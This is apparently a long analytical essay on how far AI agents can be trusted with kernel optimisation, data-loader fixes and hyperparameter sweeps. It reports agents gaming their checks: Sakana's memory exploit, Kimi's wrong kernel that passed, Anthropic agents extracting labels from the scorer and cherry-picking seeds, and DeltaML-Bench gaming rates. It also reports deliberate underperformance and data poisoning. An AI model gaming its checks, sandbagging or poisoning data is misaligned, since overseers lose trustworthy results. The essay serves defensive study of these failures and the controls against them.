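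Kernels take tables with millions or billions of entries, so no test can try every input. A GPU could run through the roughly 4.3 billion possible inputs to an operation on one 32-bit number, but an operation on two such numbers has about 18 quintillion. A test therefore samples a tiny fraction of the cases, and its designer has to guess which ones matter.

The comparison must also allow for small differences. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total, and fast kernels nearly always change the order. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a correct kernel can differ from the reference by up to 0.0006, and they set the tolerance at 0.001. With a tolerance of 0.0001, GPT-5.5's pass rate on single operations fell from 99% to 83%, largely because the stricter rule rejected legitimate kernels that sum long lists of numbers.

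Some wrong kernels produce results within the tolerance. In one problem, the kernel had to multiply each entry of a table by the target value for its column, apply a simple formula and average the results. Kimi K2.6 wrote a kernel that used the target for the entry's row instead. Because the table held more than a billion random entries, the kernel's average was almost equal to the correct one. It passed all the wider tests and ran 8.3 times as fast as PyTorch. On real data, where columns differ systematically, its result could be badly wrong.

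Code can also sometimes make the timer stop before the calculation has finished, because a GPU works in the background while the main program carries on. *MusaCoder* (2026), which trains a model to write kernels, lists this among the known ways to cheat, along with changing the benchmark's settings and calling forbidden PyTorch operations. Its test program classifies cheating separately so that the training doesn't reward it.

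In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI ran into this problem after announcing an "AI CUDA Engineer", which turned PyTorch code into kernels for Nvidia GPUs and then improved them by repeated search. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) records both the claim and its failure. Outsiders could not reproduce the results, and Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that one of them measured a threefold slowdown. Within days the company admitted that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check.

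The Stanford lab describes a trick of this kind, in which the kernel does nothing and the test program reads the kernel's output from memory that already holds the correct answer. A kernel that does nothing is also very fast, so a search for speed will keep it. This is specification gaming, and it doesn't require bad intent. Sakana's system generated many candidates and kept the best-scoring ones, so it was likely to find any hole in the scoring program eventually. A stronger agent that makes more attempts is even more likely to find one.

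Better tests since then have not removed the problem. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) re-examined a public collection of machine-written kernels that the original test program had accepted as correct, and found 39.5% of them broken in ways that no numerical tolerance could account for. Such a kernel might give a different answer each time it runs, fail on a different table size, or hide an infinite value that should have warned engineers of a fault. As evidence that the new checker isn't too strict, the paper reports that the checker passed a kernel already known to be correct and agreed with KernelBench's own correctness code 98.5% of the time. The 39.5% figure describes one collection and won't hold for every agent, but it shows that many kernels reported as correct can be broken. *KernelAudit* (2026) audits both kernels and the programs that validate them.

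### A rounding error that adds up

A tiny error in a kernel can ruin a training run, even if whoever wrote the kernel meant no harm. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, investigated a fault that users had been reporting for more than two years. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using FlashAttention in a 16-bit format called BF16. Training went well for several thousand steps, and then the model's error suddenly shot up.

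BF16 keeps only two or three significant digits. In one addition that Qiu and Yao traced, the exact sum was −4.70399 and the computer stored −4.71875, a difference of about 0.0148, or 0.3%. Zhang and colleagues' tolerance for BF16 allows a difference of 0.01 plus 1% of the correct value. That is about 0.057 here, so this result would pass.

Now suppose, as a simplification, that every training step adds one error of this size to a weight, multiplied by a step size of 0.001. If the errors are as likely to be positive as negative, they mostly cancel, and after n steps the total is typically about

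0.0148 × 0.001 × √n

If they all have the same sign, nothing cancels, and the total is

0.0148 × 0.001 × n

| Steps | Typical total, random signs | Total, same sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000015 | 0.000015 |
| 100 | 0.00015 | 0.0015 |
| 10,000 | 0.0015 | 0.15 |

GPT-2's weights start out at around 0.02 in size. After 10,000 steps, one kernel's random errors have moved a weight by less than a tenth of that size, while another kernel's errors, all in the same direction, have moved it by seven times that size. A test that compares the outputs of a single call can't distinguish the two kernels, because their individual errors are the same size.

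Real training is more complicated, since the optimizer rescales each update and later steps can correct some of the drift. But Qiu and Yao found the same basic pattern. Attention multiplies numbers by weights between 0 and 1 and adds the results. In the failing runs, several of these weights were exactly 1 and the numbers were mostly negative, so the sums kept rounding in the same direction. The errors also pushed the model's weights in a similar direction from step to step. When Qiu and Yao changed the calculation slightly to keep the attention weights below 1, training stayed stable for 600,000 steps.

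Random test inputs are unlikely to reproduce this combination, which appeared only after the model had trained for a while. Experts wrote FlashAttention and thousands of people used it, yet the fault was not found quickly. The resulting failure was obvious, but a smaller bias that made the model slightly worse at some tasks would be much harder to trace to a kernel. Nobody has shown that an ill-intentioned agent could design such a bias to produce a particular effect, and doing so would probably be difficult without access to the model.

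### How much trust an accepted kernel takes

An agent writing a kernel needs little trust because it can work in a sealed container without the weights, the training data or a network connection. It needs little context, mainly the operation, the table sizes and the type of GPU. The sizes can help it write a faster kernel. In one problem, GPT-5.5 wrote a loop for exactly 64 channels, and the fixed number let the compiler produce a kernel 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Knowing the range of the test values, however, mostly helps an agent cheat. For the cases where shortcuts had survived their tests, Zhang and colleagues removed both the test inputs and the dimensions from the instructions, and the new kernels no longer contained the shortcuts. A laboratory could give its agents the sizes and keep the values secret.

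An accepted kernel clearly fails one of the tests for a low-trust subtask because its reach is wide. Accepting it can also widen access, because the finished code loads into the training program, which has the weights and the data open. Any ordinary program code delivered with the kernel could read them. A laboratory can prevent this by accepting only the part that runs on the GPU and having a trusted engineer write the few lines that call it.

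It can also give the agent a narrower job. For example, AlphaEvolve improved Gemini with a rule for choosing tiles. If existing, trusted code still does the multiplication, a bad rule can make training slower or change the rounding a little, but it can't replace the multiplication with a different operation. The narrower job also limits the speedups the agent can find.

For a kernel written from scratch, no single remedy covers every fault:

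| Fault | Wider input tests | Proof in exact arithmetic | Trial run beside the old kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut for positive numbers | Negative inputs reveal it | Reveals it | Reveals it only if a table has the test's dimensions |
| Row and column mixed up | Random inputs can miss it | Reveals it | Probably reveals it |
| Rounding biased in one direction | Likely to miss it | Misses it | Reveals it if the trial is long enough |
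| Hidden response to one rare input | Likely to miss it | Reveals it if the proof covers all the code | Reveals it only if the input occurs |

Testing kernels on a wider range of inputs is the remedy that takes the least effort. Zhang and colleagues ran each kernel on the original inputs and on those inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. For 14% of the problems, they found accepted kernels that failed. They then had two language models read the code of the 453 kernels that had passed and were still faster than PyTorch. Both models flagged six, of which the team judged four to be cheating and two legitimate. One model alone flagged eight others that used incorrect algebra but stayed within the tolerance. The wider tests caught most of the faults that the team knew about but let through at least 12 wrong kernels.

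An agent that learns which tests it failed can also adjust its code to pass them without fixing the fault, as Zhang and colleagues warn. A laboratory should therefore keep separate tests for the final decision and never show the agent their results. Some of the test inputs could come from real training runs, which would include patterns that random numbers lack.

A proof that the new kernel always computes the same thing as the old one would be far stronger evidence than tests on any sample of inputs. Google required something close to such a proof when AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from a circuit on one of its AI chips. The change had to pass verification that the circuit still worked correctly before it went into the design. Methods for proving things about GPU kernels are much less mature. *LARK* (2026) reports that an earlier system, ProofWright, could prove that kernels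 use memory safely, but could prove equivalence only for simple kernels that treat each number separately, with people preparing the code and checking the annotations by hand. The paper also notes that a proof is only as trustworthy as the statement it proves. Audits have found formal statements that left out conditions or proved nothing of interest, and some models that were supposed to annotate a program for verification changed the program instead.

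Proofs that treat numbers as exact also miss rounding errors. Qiu and Yao's repaired attention calculation is mathematically identical to the one that made training fail and differs only in rounding, so a proof in exact arithmetic would have held for both. A proof that could tell them apart would have to follow the rounding through the whole calculation and account for the numbers that arise during training.

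Engineers can test this directly with a trial run, in which they train two copies of a small model, one with the old kernel and one with the new, and compare them. Qiu and Yao recorded the sequence of data batches from a failed run and replayed it in every later experiment, so a difference between runs could not come from the data. A laboratory could do the same before accepting a kernel. The trial must be long enough, since a 500-step trial would have missed a failure that appeared after several thousand steps. It must also resemble the real run, because a small model may never develop the patterns that cause trouble in a large one. Watching for early signs of trouble, such as weights that grow unusually fast, makes a short trial more informative.

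Trials use up some of the time that the kernel saves. If a kernel shortens training by 1% and its trial takes half a percent of the main run's time, the trial uses up half the gain from the first run. Later runs can make up for that time, but a laboratory with hundreds of proposed kernels can't run a long trial for each one. It could reserve long trials for kernels meant for the main training run, and let small experiments use others after quicker checks.

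Rollback limits the damage from faults that the tests miss. Keeping the old kernel behind a switch lets engineers return to it in minutes, but weights trained with the faulty kernel keep its effects. To remove those effects, the laboratory has to retrain from a checkpoint saved before the change, so it needs a record of which kernels produced each checkpoint. If engineers discover the fault months later, after the model has gone to customers or generated training data for its successor, switching back to the old kernel fixes only future runs.

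## Data-loader fixes: a small change whose errors are silent

A test program can compare a new kernel with an old one that already works. With a faulty data loader, the old version has the bug, so an exact match with it would suggest that the bug is still there. The fix may take only three lines, but a reviewer needs a much longer description of what the loader should do to judge whether those lines are correct.

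### What a data loader does

A data loader gets examples from storage to the processors in five steps:

1. It reads documents or images from storage.
2. It shuffles them, so that the model doesn't get all the law reports one week and all the poetry the next.
3. It transforms them, for example by cutting text into tokens or cropping a picture.
4. It groups them into batches.
5. It sends each machine its own share.

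PyTorch's official documentation for *torch.utils.data* lists settings for the loading order, batching and number of worker processes. Large jobs use several workers because one often can't load data fast enough for the GPUs. Each worker has its own copy of the dataset object. According to the comments in PyTorch's *worker.py*, a worker can look up its own number and the total number of workers, which lets a programmer assign each one a different part of the data. If the programmer forgets, eight workers can deliver every document eight times.

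A program usually stops with an error only when it can't process its input, such as a missing file or a table with the wrong dimensions. If a data loader supplies the same document eight times, each copy is still valid text, so training continues and the loss falls as usual. The loss measures how well the model predicts the text it receives, whether or not that is the right text. Repeated documents can even lower the loss, because they are easier to predict. The finished model is slightly worse, or just different, and the laboratory has no correct model to compare it with.

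### The random-seed bug

In 2021 the programmer Tanel Pärnamaa publicized a bug of this kind in programs that combined PyTorch with NumPy, a widely used numerical library. It affected augmentation, which randomly changes training images, for instance by cropping or flipping them, so that the model sees more variety.

A computer's "random" numbers come from a formula that starts from a value called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. On Linux, PyTorch created its workers by copying the running program, along with the state of NumPy's random-number generator. It gave each worker a different seed for PyTorch's generator but left NumPy's unchanged, so every worker drew the same NumPy numbers. If the first worker cropped its first picture 12 pixels from the left, every other worker cropped its own first picture at the same place.

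A contributor to the PyTorch forum thread *Random seed is reset inside DataLoader?* pointed out that the same numbers also came back in every epoch, or pass through the data. This happened because each epoch's new workers were copies of a main program whose NumPy state had not changed. Suppose four workers split 10,000 pictures evenly in each of ten epochs, with one random number per picture. The programmer expects 100,000 separate draws, but all four workers use the same 2,500 numbers in every epoch, so the whole run contains only 2,500 different draws.

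Pärnamaa downloaded more than 100,000 code repositories that used PyTorch and reported the fault in over 95% of a subset limited to projects that used NumPy's random numbers with several workers. The figure therefore does not apply to all PyTorch projects, and it does not show how often the fault damaged models. The security firm Trail of Bits rates the problem as low impact in *numpy-in-pytorch-datasets*, its automatic rule for flagging such code. Still, the combination was common enough to make researchers worry about finished work. The blog post *Reassessing adversarial training with fixed data augmentation* describes a researcher who realised that nearly all his projects used it and went back to ask how far it had affected his field.

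Ordinary tests passed because the pictures had the right sizes and labels. The numbers varied within each worker, so anyone who looked at a single batch saw varied crops. By default, PyTorch loads data in the main program, without extra workers, so a quick test with the default settings made no copies. Only someone who compared batches from different workers or epochs could see the repetition.

Some users didn't consider it a bug. PyTorch's documentation covered the behaviour, developers had discussed it since 2018, and one forum contributor blamed NumPy for keeping its seed when a program copies itself. An agent testing the loader against its documentation would have passed it, even though few users wanted this behaviour.

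The repair nearly introduced another silent fault. PyTorch's developers decided to seed NumPy separately in each worker, but their method did not work with older versions of NumPy. PyTorch's *Add `generate_state` for NumPy seeding* explains that one option was to reuse the seed of Python's built-in generator. The two generators share an algorithm, so they would have produced identical sequences. The developers credit a contributor with noticing this. Reusing the seed would have passed a test that only checked for differences between workers.

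### Tools that look for silent errors

A rule like the one from Trail of Bits can find a known mistake in new code, but finding unfamiliar mistakes takes a more general method.

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collects 88 silent training errors with known causes. About a third came from users' own code and another third from training frameworks. In one case, some of the weights of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, drifted apart across GPUs that were supposed to hold identical copies. Loss and accuracy looked normal, and the developers found the fault only after ten days, while investigating a different one.

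The team's tool, TrainCheck, runs trusted example programs, records what happens inside them, and infers rules that held throughout and the conditions under which each applies. It then checks new training runs against those rules. For example, one rule required the number of items entering a processing step to equal the number coming out. This rule exposed a fault in the input processor for the Pixtral model, which kept only the first item of each batch.

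Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real errors, including one in which workers shared a seed. TrainCheck caught 18 of them within one training step of the fault occurring. Monitors that tracked signals such as loss and accuracy caught two, and in both the model had stopped learning. TrainCheck missed a miscalculation that ended training too early and a fault confined to the code that saves checkpoints.

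TrainCheck learns its rules from example programs, so a fault in those programs can prevent it from learning the rule that would expose the fault. This could easily happen with a mistake as widespread as the seed bug. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about comparing training programs that share the same new code. The paper's system, which Amazon uses in production, takes its references from elsewhere. To check the data, it passes every row of several sample datasets through the training framework and compares the resulting tokens and labels with those from the model's official tools.

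In September and October 2026, Plumbline found 61 problems across five models and three frameworks. Thirty-two were silent, and at least 16 of those were in runs that had passed checks for stable training. Twelve problems, eleven of them silent, involved the wrong tokens or the wrong loss mask, which marks the tokens that the model should learn to predict. In one, the mask skipped the marker that closes each reply, so the model was not trained to end its answers. The data check found most of these problems before any training.

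These are Amazon's results for its own system, and nobody knows how many faults it missed. The system also needs an official release to compare with, which a laboratory doesn't have for a model it is still developing. Most training teams have less protection than this. *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (Jiang and Huang, 2026) describes current practice as relying on coarse, noisy signals that teams sample only occasionally. *torchtest2* (2026), a set of quick checks for PyTorch models, cites surveys that found few practical automatic tests for the individual parts of machine-learning programs.

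### What "correct" means for a loader

An agent that speeds up a kernel has one number to improve, once the output is right. Giving an agent a similar score for a loader would be risky. If the score were documents per second, the agent could raise it by skipping files that are slow to read. A laboratory has to write out the properties it wants, and the list is long:

| Property | What a program can test | What remains open |
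|---|---|---|
| Every intended document arrives | Compare the document numbers going in and coming out | Whether the right documents are on the list |
| No unplanned duplicates | Count exact copies | How similar two versions of a news story must be to count as one |
| No test questions in the training data | Search for exact matches | Paraphrases and translations |
| Right order | The same seed gives the same order, and the order changes between epochs | Whether another order would train a better model |
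| Right proportions | Count the tokens from each source | Which proportions to aim for |
| Correct tokens, labels and masks | Compare every row with the output of an independent program | Mistakes that both programs share |
| Independent random changes | Compare the draws of different workers and epochs | Subtler kinds of repetition |
| A separate share for each machine | Compare document numbers across machines | Very little |
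| A restarted run continues from the right place | Compare the saved position with the resumed one | Very little |

Programs can test every property at least partly, but thinking of the properties is harder. Before 2021, few people would have listed independent random changes, and testing the other properties would not have revealed the seed bug. Of the open questions, finding paraphrased test questions is a technical problem that better software may reduce, but choosing the proportions is a research decision that an agent fixing a loader shouldn't make by accident.

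One of these tests searches the training data for test questions, so it needs access to both. An agent that can read the questions could leak them into the data, so the search should run somewhere the agent can't see and return only the ID numbers of the documents to remove.

### Reading the data and changing it

Loader faults often depend on particular files. If a loader silently skips documents whose titles contain an unusual character, an agent may never guess the cause from the code alone, but may find it in a minute by opening the skipped files. Those files could contain personal information, licensed books or users' conversations, so the fastest diagnosis may require access that the laboratory would rather not give.

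Permission to edit the data loader is close to permission to edit the training data. The model learns from what the loader delivers, and whoever writes the loader's code can change that, even if the laboratory has made its data files read-only.

Changing a tiny fraction of the training data can change how a model behaves. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, is the largest study so far of deliberate tampering with training data. It covers 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents written for the purpose were enough to make models of every size produce nonsense under one specific condition, while 100 were not. The number needed hardly depended on model size, even though the largest models trained on more than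 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The fault induced in the study, producing nonsense, is simple and fairly harmless. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, which earlier studies found harder to instil. In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect. The documents were also deliberately made to cause the fault, so the study is no evidence that a loader which accidentally repeats 250 ordinary pages would do comparable harm.

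The finding mainly affects which checks on a loader are worth trusting. The documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, far too few to show up in a count of how much code or prose the data contains. Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main obstacle is getting chosen material into the training set at all. An agent with permission to edit the loader has already passed it.

### Ways to reduce the trust

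A laboratory can keep real documents from an agent by giving it made-up data. An engineer might create 1,000 short documents, each containing only its own number, and run them through the loader. Missing, repeated or misplaced numbers show what went wrong. But the made-up data must include the oddities that cause real faults. Nine of the problems that Plumbline found depended on the length of the text. One model trained normally on rows of a few hundred tokens, then ran out of memory on a dataset with rows of up to 4,914 tokens. That failure was at least obvious. When a fault appears only with real files, an engineer can inspect them and build an artificial file with the same peculiarity.

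Fixed reference batches guard against unintended changes. The laboratory saves the loader's exact output for a small dataset and compares every later version's output with it. If a change is only meant to make the loader faster, the two outputs should match to the last bit. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar bit-for-bit comparison to debug production training at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company. But a real fix changes the output, so somebody must then approve a new reference. If the agent can replace the reference without approval, the check is worthless. And if the saved output already contains a mistake, the check can preserve it for years.

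Checksums are the strongest protection against added or altered documents. A checksum is a short code calculated from data, and with a good formula any change to the data will almost certainly change the code. Trusted engineers could prepare a list of approved documents with a checksum for each. A separate program, which the agent can't edit, would then check every document after the loader selects it and before anything transforms it. This would detect one foreign document among billions, which a count of proportions can't do. At four bytes per token, 260 billion tokens take up about a terabyte, which a computer processing a gigabyte a second would check in about 17 minutes.

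Checksums can also help with diagnosis. TrainCheck records them instead of the numbers inside a model, mainly to save space, because its rules usually check only whether two things are equal. Similarly, an agent could discover from checksums alone that two workers are delivering the same documents. However, checksums taken before the transformation cannot reveal wrong tokens or masks, which have to be found by comparison with an independent program, as at Amazon. They also cannot show whether the approved list is right. If someone complains that a filter removes too much medical text, the repair changes the list, and a person should decide on that change.

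Finally, a laboratory can apply the principle of least privilege by separating diagnosis from write access. One agent reads the logs and, if necessary, a few real documents, but can't edit code or use the network. Another writes the repair using made-up data. Amazon's less strict arrangement shares some of these features. Its agent chooses which checks to run and proposes changes, but can't alter the rules for passing. A second agent reconstructs each finding from the raw records, and a person confirms it and decides on critical changes.

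The separation fails if the second agent trusts the first. A mistaken or dishonest diagnosis could lead the second agent to write a harmful repair in good faith, and it would have no real data to check the diagnosis against. An engineer can guard against this by writing down in advance what the repair should change. If the loader skipped 312 files, the new version should deliver those 312 and leave the other documents as they were. She can run both versions on the same data and reject the repair if anything else differs. This works well for skipped files but less well for a shuffling fault, where a correct repair may change the position of every document. She can still require both versions to deliver the same documents, but she has to test the new order separately.

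## Hyperparameter sweeps: when the output is evidence

When an agent runs a hyperparameter sweep, the laboratory gets a claim, for instance that a learning rate of 0.003 works best, and people use such claims to decide how to train the next model. The laboratory could delete the agent's sweep code the same day, unlike the code for a repaired data loader, which later training runs will use.

Hyperparameters include the learning rate, the batch size and the number of layers. The learning rate is the optimizer's step size, and training is slow if it is too low or unstable if it is too high. In the simplest sweep, an engineer picks a few values for each hyperparameter and trains a model with every combination. Four values for each of three hyperparameters require 64 runs, so engineers use small models and often try only a random selection of combinations. They usually compare the results by validation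 loss, which is the model's error on text it did not train on.

### A hundred experiments a night

An agent can also run a looser kind of sweep, in which it looks at each result before choosing the next experiment. The best-known example is Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), a small program that the AI researcher released in March 2026. One file, prepare.py, loads the data and computes the score. Another, train.py, builds and trains a small language model. The agent works in a loop:

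1. It edits train.py, where it may change anything.
2. The new version trains for five minutes on one GPU.
3. The code in prepare.py measures the validation loss.
4. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change. If not, it restores the previous version.

The loop runs about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night. With one editable file, one score and a time limit, it looks much like a bounded subtask, except in the access it gives the agent. Karpathy tells users to "disable all permissions" so the agent can work unattended. The scoring code is in prepare.py, which he marked "do not modify", but in the basic setup nothing else protects it.

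A programmer who ran the loop overnight on a rented GPU described the results in an article for the technology publisher O'Reilly. The agent ran 40 experiments, kept nine changes and discarded 28, and three runs crashed. Validation loss improved by 5.9%. Then progress stopped, and the programmer started reading the logs. A linter, a program that automatically tidies code, had been changing one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 every time the agent saved the file. The agent checked the changes recorded in Git but never looked at the file that actually ran, which wasted about four hours of computing. The scores were real, but those logged for a learning rate of 0.5 came from runs at 0.3, so the log would have misled anyone who consulted it later.

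The agent's biggest gain came from halving the batch size, which let the model take more training steps in five minutes. That may be a poor choice for a run that lasts three months. Karpathy acknowledges that his loop finds the best model for one machine and one time limit. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 140 machine-learning research tasks, reports that methods which help at small scale commonly fail at large scale. It also reports that agents were noticeably better at tuning than at inventing methods, which makes sweeps a natural job to give them.

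*How to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating* (2026), by the chip company Cerebras, describes experiments with tighter and looser instructions. In one with tighter instructions, two OpenAI models each spent six hours working with Karpathy's training program. Both found that it helped to spend more of the run gradually lowering the learning rate. Cerebras treats this agreement as a sign that the loop finds real effects. It is some evidence of that, but both models worked under the same five-minute limit and would have shared any bias it caused. In another experiment, with a vaguer goal, an agent stopped trying to save memory and began to investigate how much of a model it could switch off without losing accuracy. When the team checked after 12 hours, the agent had drifted further.

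### The decision that a sweep feeds

How much trust an agent needs to run a sweep depends on how people will use the result. A hundred five-minute runs use about eight GPU-hours, while a 90-day training run on 10,000 GPUs would use 21.6 million. If the small sweep determines a setting for the large run, an error in the sweep can waste far more compute than the sweep used.

| What the sweep decides | What a wrong answer could cost |
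|---|---|
| Where to start the next sweep | A few GPU-hours |
| The learning rate for the main training run | Weeks of computing, or a weaker model |
| How strictly to filter dangerous material from the training data | A model with abilities that the laboratory meant to keep out of it |

The agent could use almost the same script and the same access in all three cases. Its code can run in a sealed container, and deleting the container removes every direct effect of its work. But nobody can recover the compute used on a bad recommendation, and people may keep citing the result in later decisions.

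A false negative can do as much harm as a false positive. If an agent wrongly reports that a safety method doesn't work, colleagues will probably drop the method without rerunning the experiment. Moukpe and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents deliberately underperformed when told to.

### Why the best of 100 looks better than it is

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the success of Karpathy's loop to its score, which it calls "scalar and unambiguous" because validation loss either falls or does not. But the loss can fall even if the new setting is no better, because training the same model twice gives two different scores. Each run starts from random weights and sees the data in a random order, both determined by a seed.

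Suppose an agent tries 100 settings that are all equally good. Higher scores are better, and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 0.01. Any one setting has only about a 2.3% chance of scoring more than 0.02 above its true level. The chance that at least one of the 100 does so is about 90%. On average, the best score out of K will exceed the true level by

κ × 0.01

where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 settings κ is about 2.5, so the winner looks 0.025 better than average without being better at all.

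| Equally good settings tried | Apparent lead of the best one |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.010 |
| 16 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 |

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It also affects sweeps in which some settings really are better. If the true quality of the settings varies as much as the noise does, again with a standard deviation of 0.01, the top-scoring setting of 100 will appear to beat the average by about 0.035, but only half of that difference will be real.

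Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept each version that scored better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the loop's final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 questions it had never used. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. In one task, sorting bank customers' queries, the small-set score rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy stayed about the same.

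A lucky score can also remain the best for a long time, because later candidates have to beat it. Hu and Tang saw signs of this, though they did not isolate the cause. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) found something similar in agents that revise their own software. Most of the gains recorded while the agents were revising disappeared under more careful evaluation, and repeated runs from the same starting point diverged as selection errors accumulated.

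These experiments changed prompts and software and did not train new models. A validation set with millions of words leaves much less room for luck than 16 questions do, but it doesn't reduce the variation between seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) at first compared training recipes as though a repeated run would always give the same score. When only the seed varied, the variance from training was roughly twice the variance from the choice of test questions. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), one self-training method gained 4 points of accuracy with one seed and lost 2.8 points and 1 point with two others.

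### Fresh seeds and held-out tests

Engineers can check whether the winning setting just had a lucky seed by training it again with new seeds. The new scores were not used to choose the winner, so they are as likely to be too low as too high. In the example with 100 equal settings, the average of four reruns would have a standard error of 0.005 and would probably fall within 0.01 of the true level. The apparent lead of 0.025 would almost certainly vanish. Engineers should also rerun the old setting, since its original score could have been unusually good or bad.

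Rerunning several leading settings makes sense because the best one may not have ranked first in the original sweep. Choosing among them brings back a little of the bias. If five equally good settings get four reruns each, the best average will still be about 0.006 too high. Another round of runs with fresh seeds for the final choice removes that bias. With five-minute runs, four reruns each of the top five settings and the old one take two hours, compared with about eight for the original sweep.

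A setting may score well only because it happens to suit the validation text, and rerunning it with new seeds can't correct for that. The laboratory needs a held-out test on data that neither the agent nor the selection has used. Hu and Tang found that testing on 64 held-out questions removed the average bias from a loop's reported gain and took a tenth of the resources that the search did. A single estimate was still off by about 6 points, and they calculate that detecting a gain of a few points takes a few hundred questions.

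The correction doesn't always eliminate the improvement. In *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (Moloshnikov, Kunitsyn and colleagues, 2026), agents rewrote the input and output transformations of a neural network that solves physics equations. In the selected run, an important error fell about 325-fold. Across repeated training runs from different starting weights, the average reduction was still more than 100-fold.

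*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) provides the best evidence against worrying too much about selection. In its experiments, Claude agents improved models on eight datasets for up to several hundred rounds, always with the same validation data, and performance on held-out data kept pace with validation performance throughout. The agents did just as well when the only feedback was whether a model had beaten the previous best. Luck had little influence on the outcome because most of the validation sets contained 5,000 to 50,000 examples and the agents mostly chose between methods that differed by a lot. A sweep over nearly identical settings late in a project is much less protected against luck.

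Bertran and colleagues also gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. This gap arose mostly because the agents had trained their models on the validation examples, not by chance.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic reported on agents that researched how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one, a problem where a single score measures the results. People would face a similar problem in supervising an AI system more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with 0.5 billion parameters as the teacher and one with 4 billion as the student. The student had to learn from the teacher's unreliable labels which of two chat replies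 people preferred.

The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the student to 75% scores 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6, each given a broad direction by a person, reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

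As precautions, Anthropic kept the correct labels out of the agents' containers and used a remote program for scoring. But agents could submit answers as often as they liked, and some used the scores to cheat. They changed only their answer to one uncertain question and saw from the score which answer was right. They also trained with many seeds, picked the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation. On a related coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, so they didn't need the teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours.

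The researchers concede that unlimited submissions effectively turned their test set into a validation set, so the 0.97 was selected on that set and is probably too high. Some of the progress was real, since the best method also worked on mathematics and coding data that the agents had not used to develop it. A second method worked only on mathematics. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. This was one attempt with one method, and they suspect they implemented it poorly. Still, the result shows that a method can score almost perfectly on two small models without clearly improving a large one.

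The agents cheated by using the score, which they needed to do the job, so tighter file permissions would not have stopped them. The yes-or-no feedback that Bertran and colleagues tested would not be enough either, since an agent that changes one answer only needs to know whether the score went up. A program that ignored improvements below a fixed margin would make single labels much harder to extract.

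### DeltaML-Bench

DeltaML-Bench, published in August 2026, tested agents on messier work. Its 48 tasks come from research papers that appeared after January 2024. In each task, the agent gets the paper, its code, the data and a GPU, and has to beat the published result. Moukpe and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both more than a year old, with two scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in a loop). Modular came from METR's earlier benchmark, while the team's own scaffold, ARG, tries several approaches and backtracks from failures. Each combination of model and scaffold had either four six-hour attempts or two twelve-hour attempts.

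| Model and scaffold | Beat the published result (6 h / 12 h) | Flagged for specification gaming (6 h / 12 h) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Modular | 24.5% / 22.9% | 33.3% / 47.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, ARG | 30.2% / 19.8% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-5, Modular | 9.4% / 15.6% | 10.9% / 9.4% |
| GPT-5, ARG | 33.9% / 49.0% | 0% / 0% |

To detect gaming, the team used a program to search the agents' code for hard-coded results. The program also checked for saved models and logs of plausible size, and for an error that fell during training. A language model then reviewed the record of each run. These checks are designed to catch made-up results, which are worse than lucky ones because there may have been no experiment behind them.

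Moukpe and colleagues did not measure how often their checks miss cheating or raise false alarms, so the zeros mean only that the checks detected no cheating. They also don't know which feature of ARG explains the difference. Any improvement over the published figure, however small, counted as a success. In every combination, five of the 48 tasks supplied more than half of the total improvement. Even so, the comparison shows that the software around a model can greatly affect how trustworthy the model's evidence is.

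The choice of model matters too. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), two agents worked in identical loops on recordings of Quran recitation. One tended to choose general solutions even when they scored worse. The other memorised the rows on which its score depended, and a laboratory that looked only at the score would have chosen that agent.

### Checking the evidence

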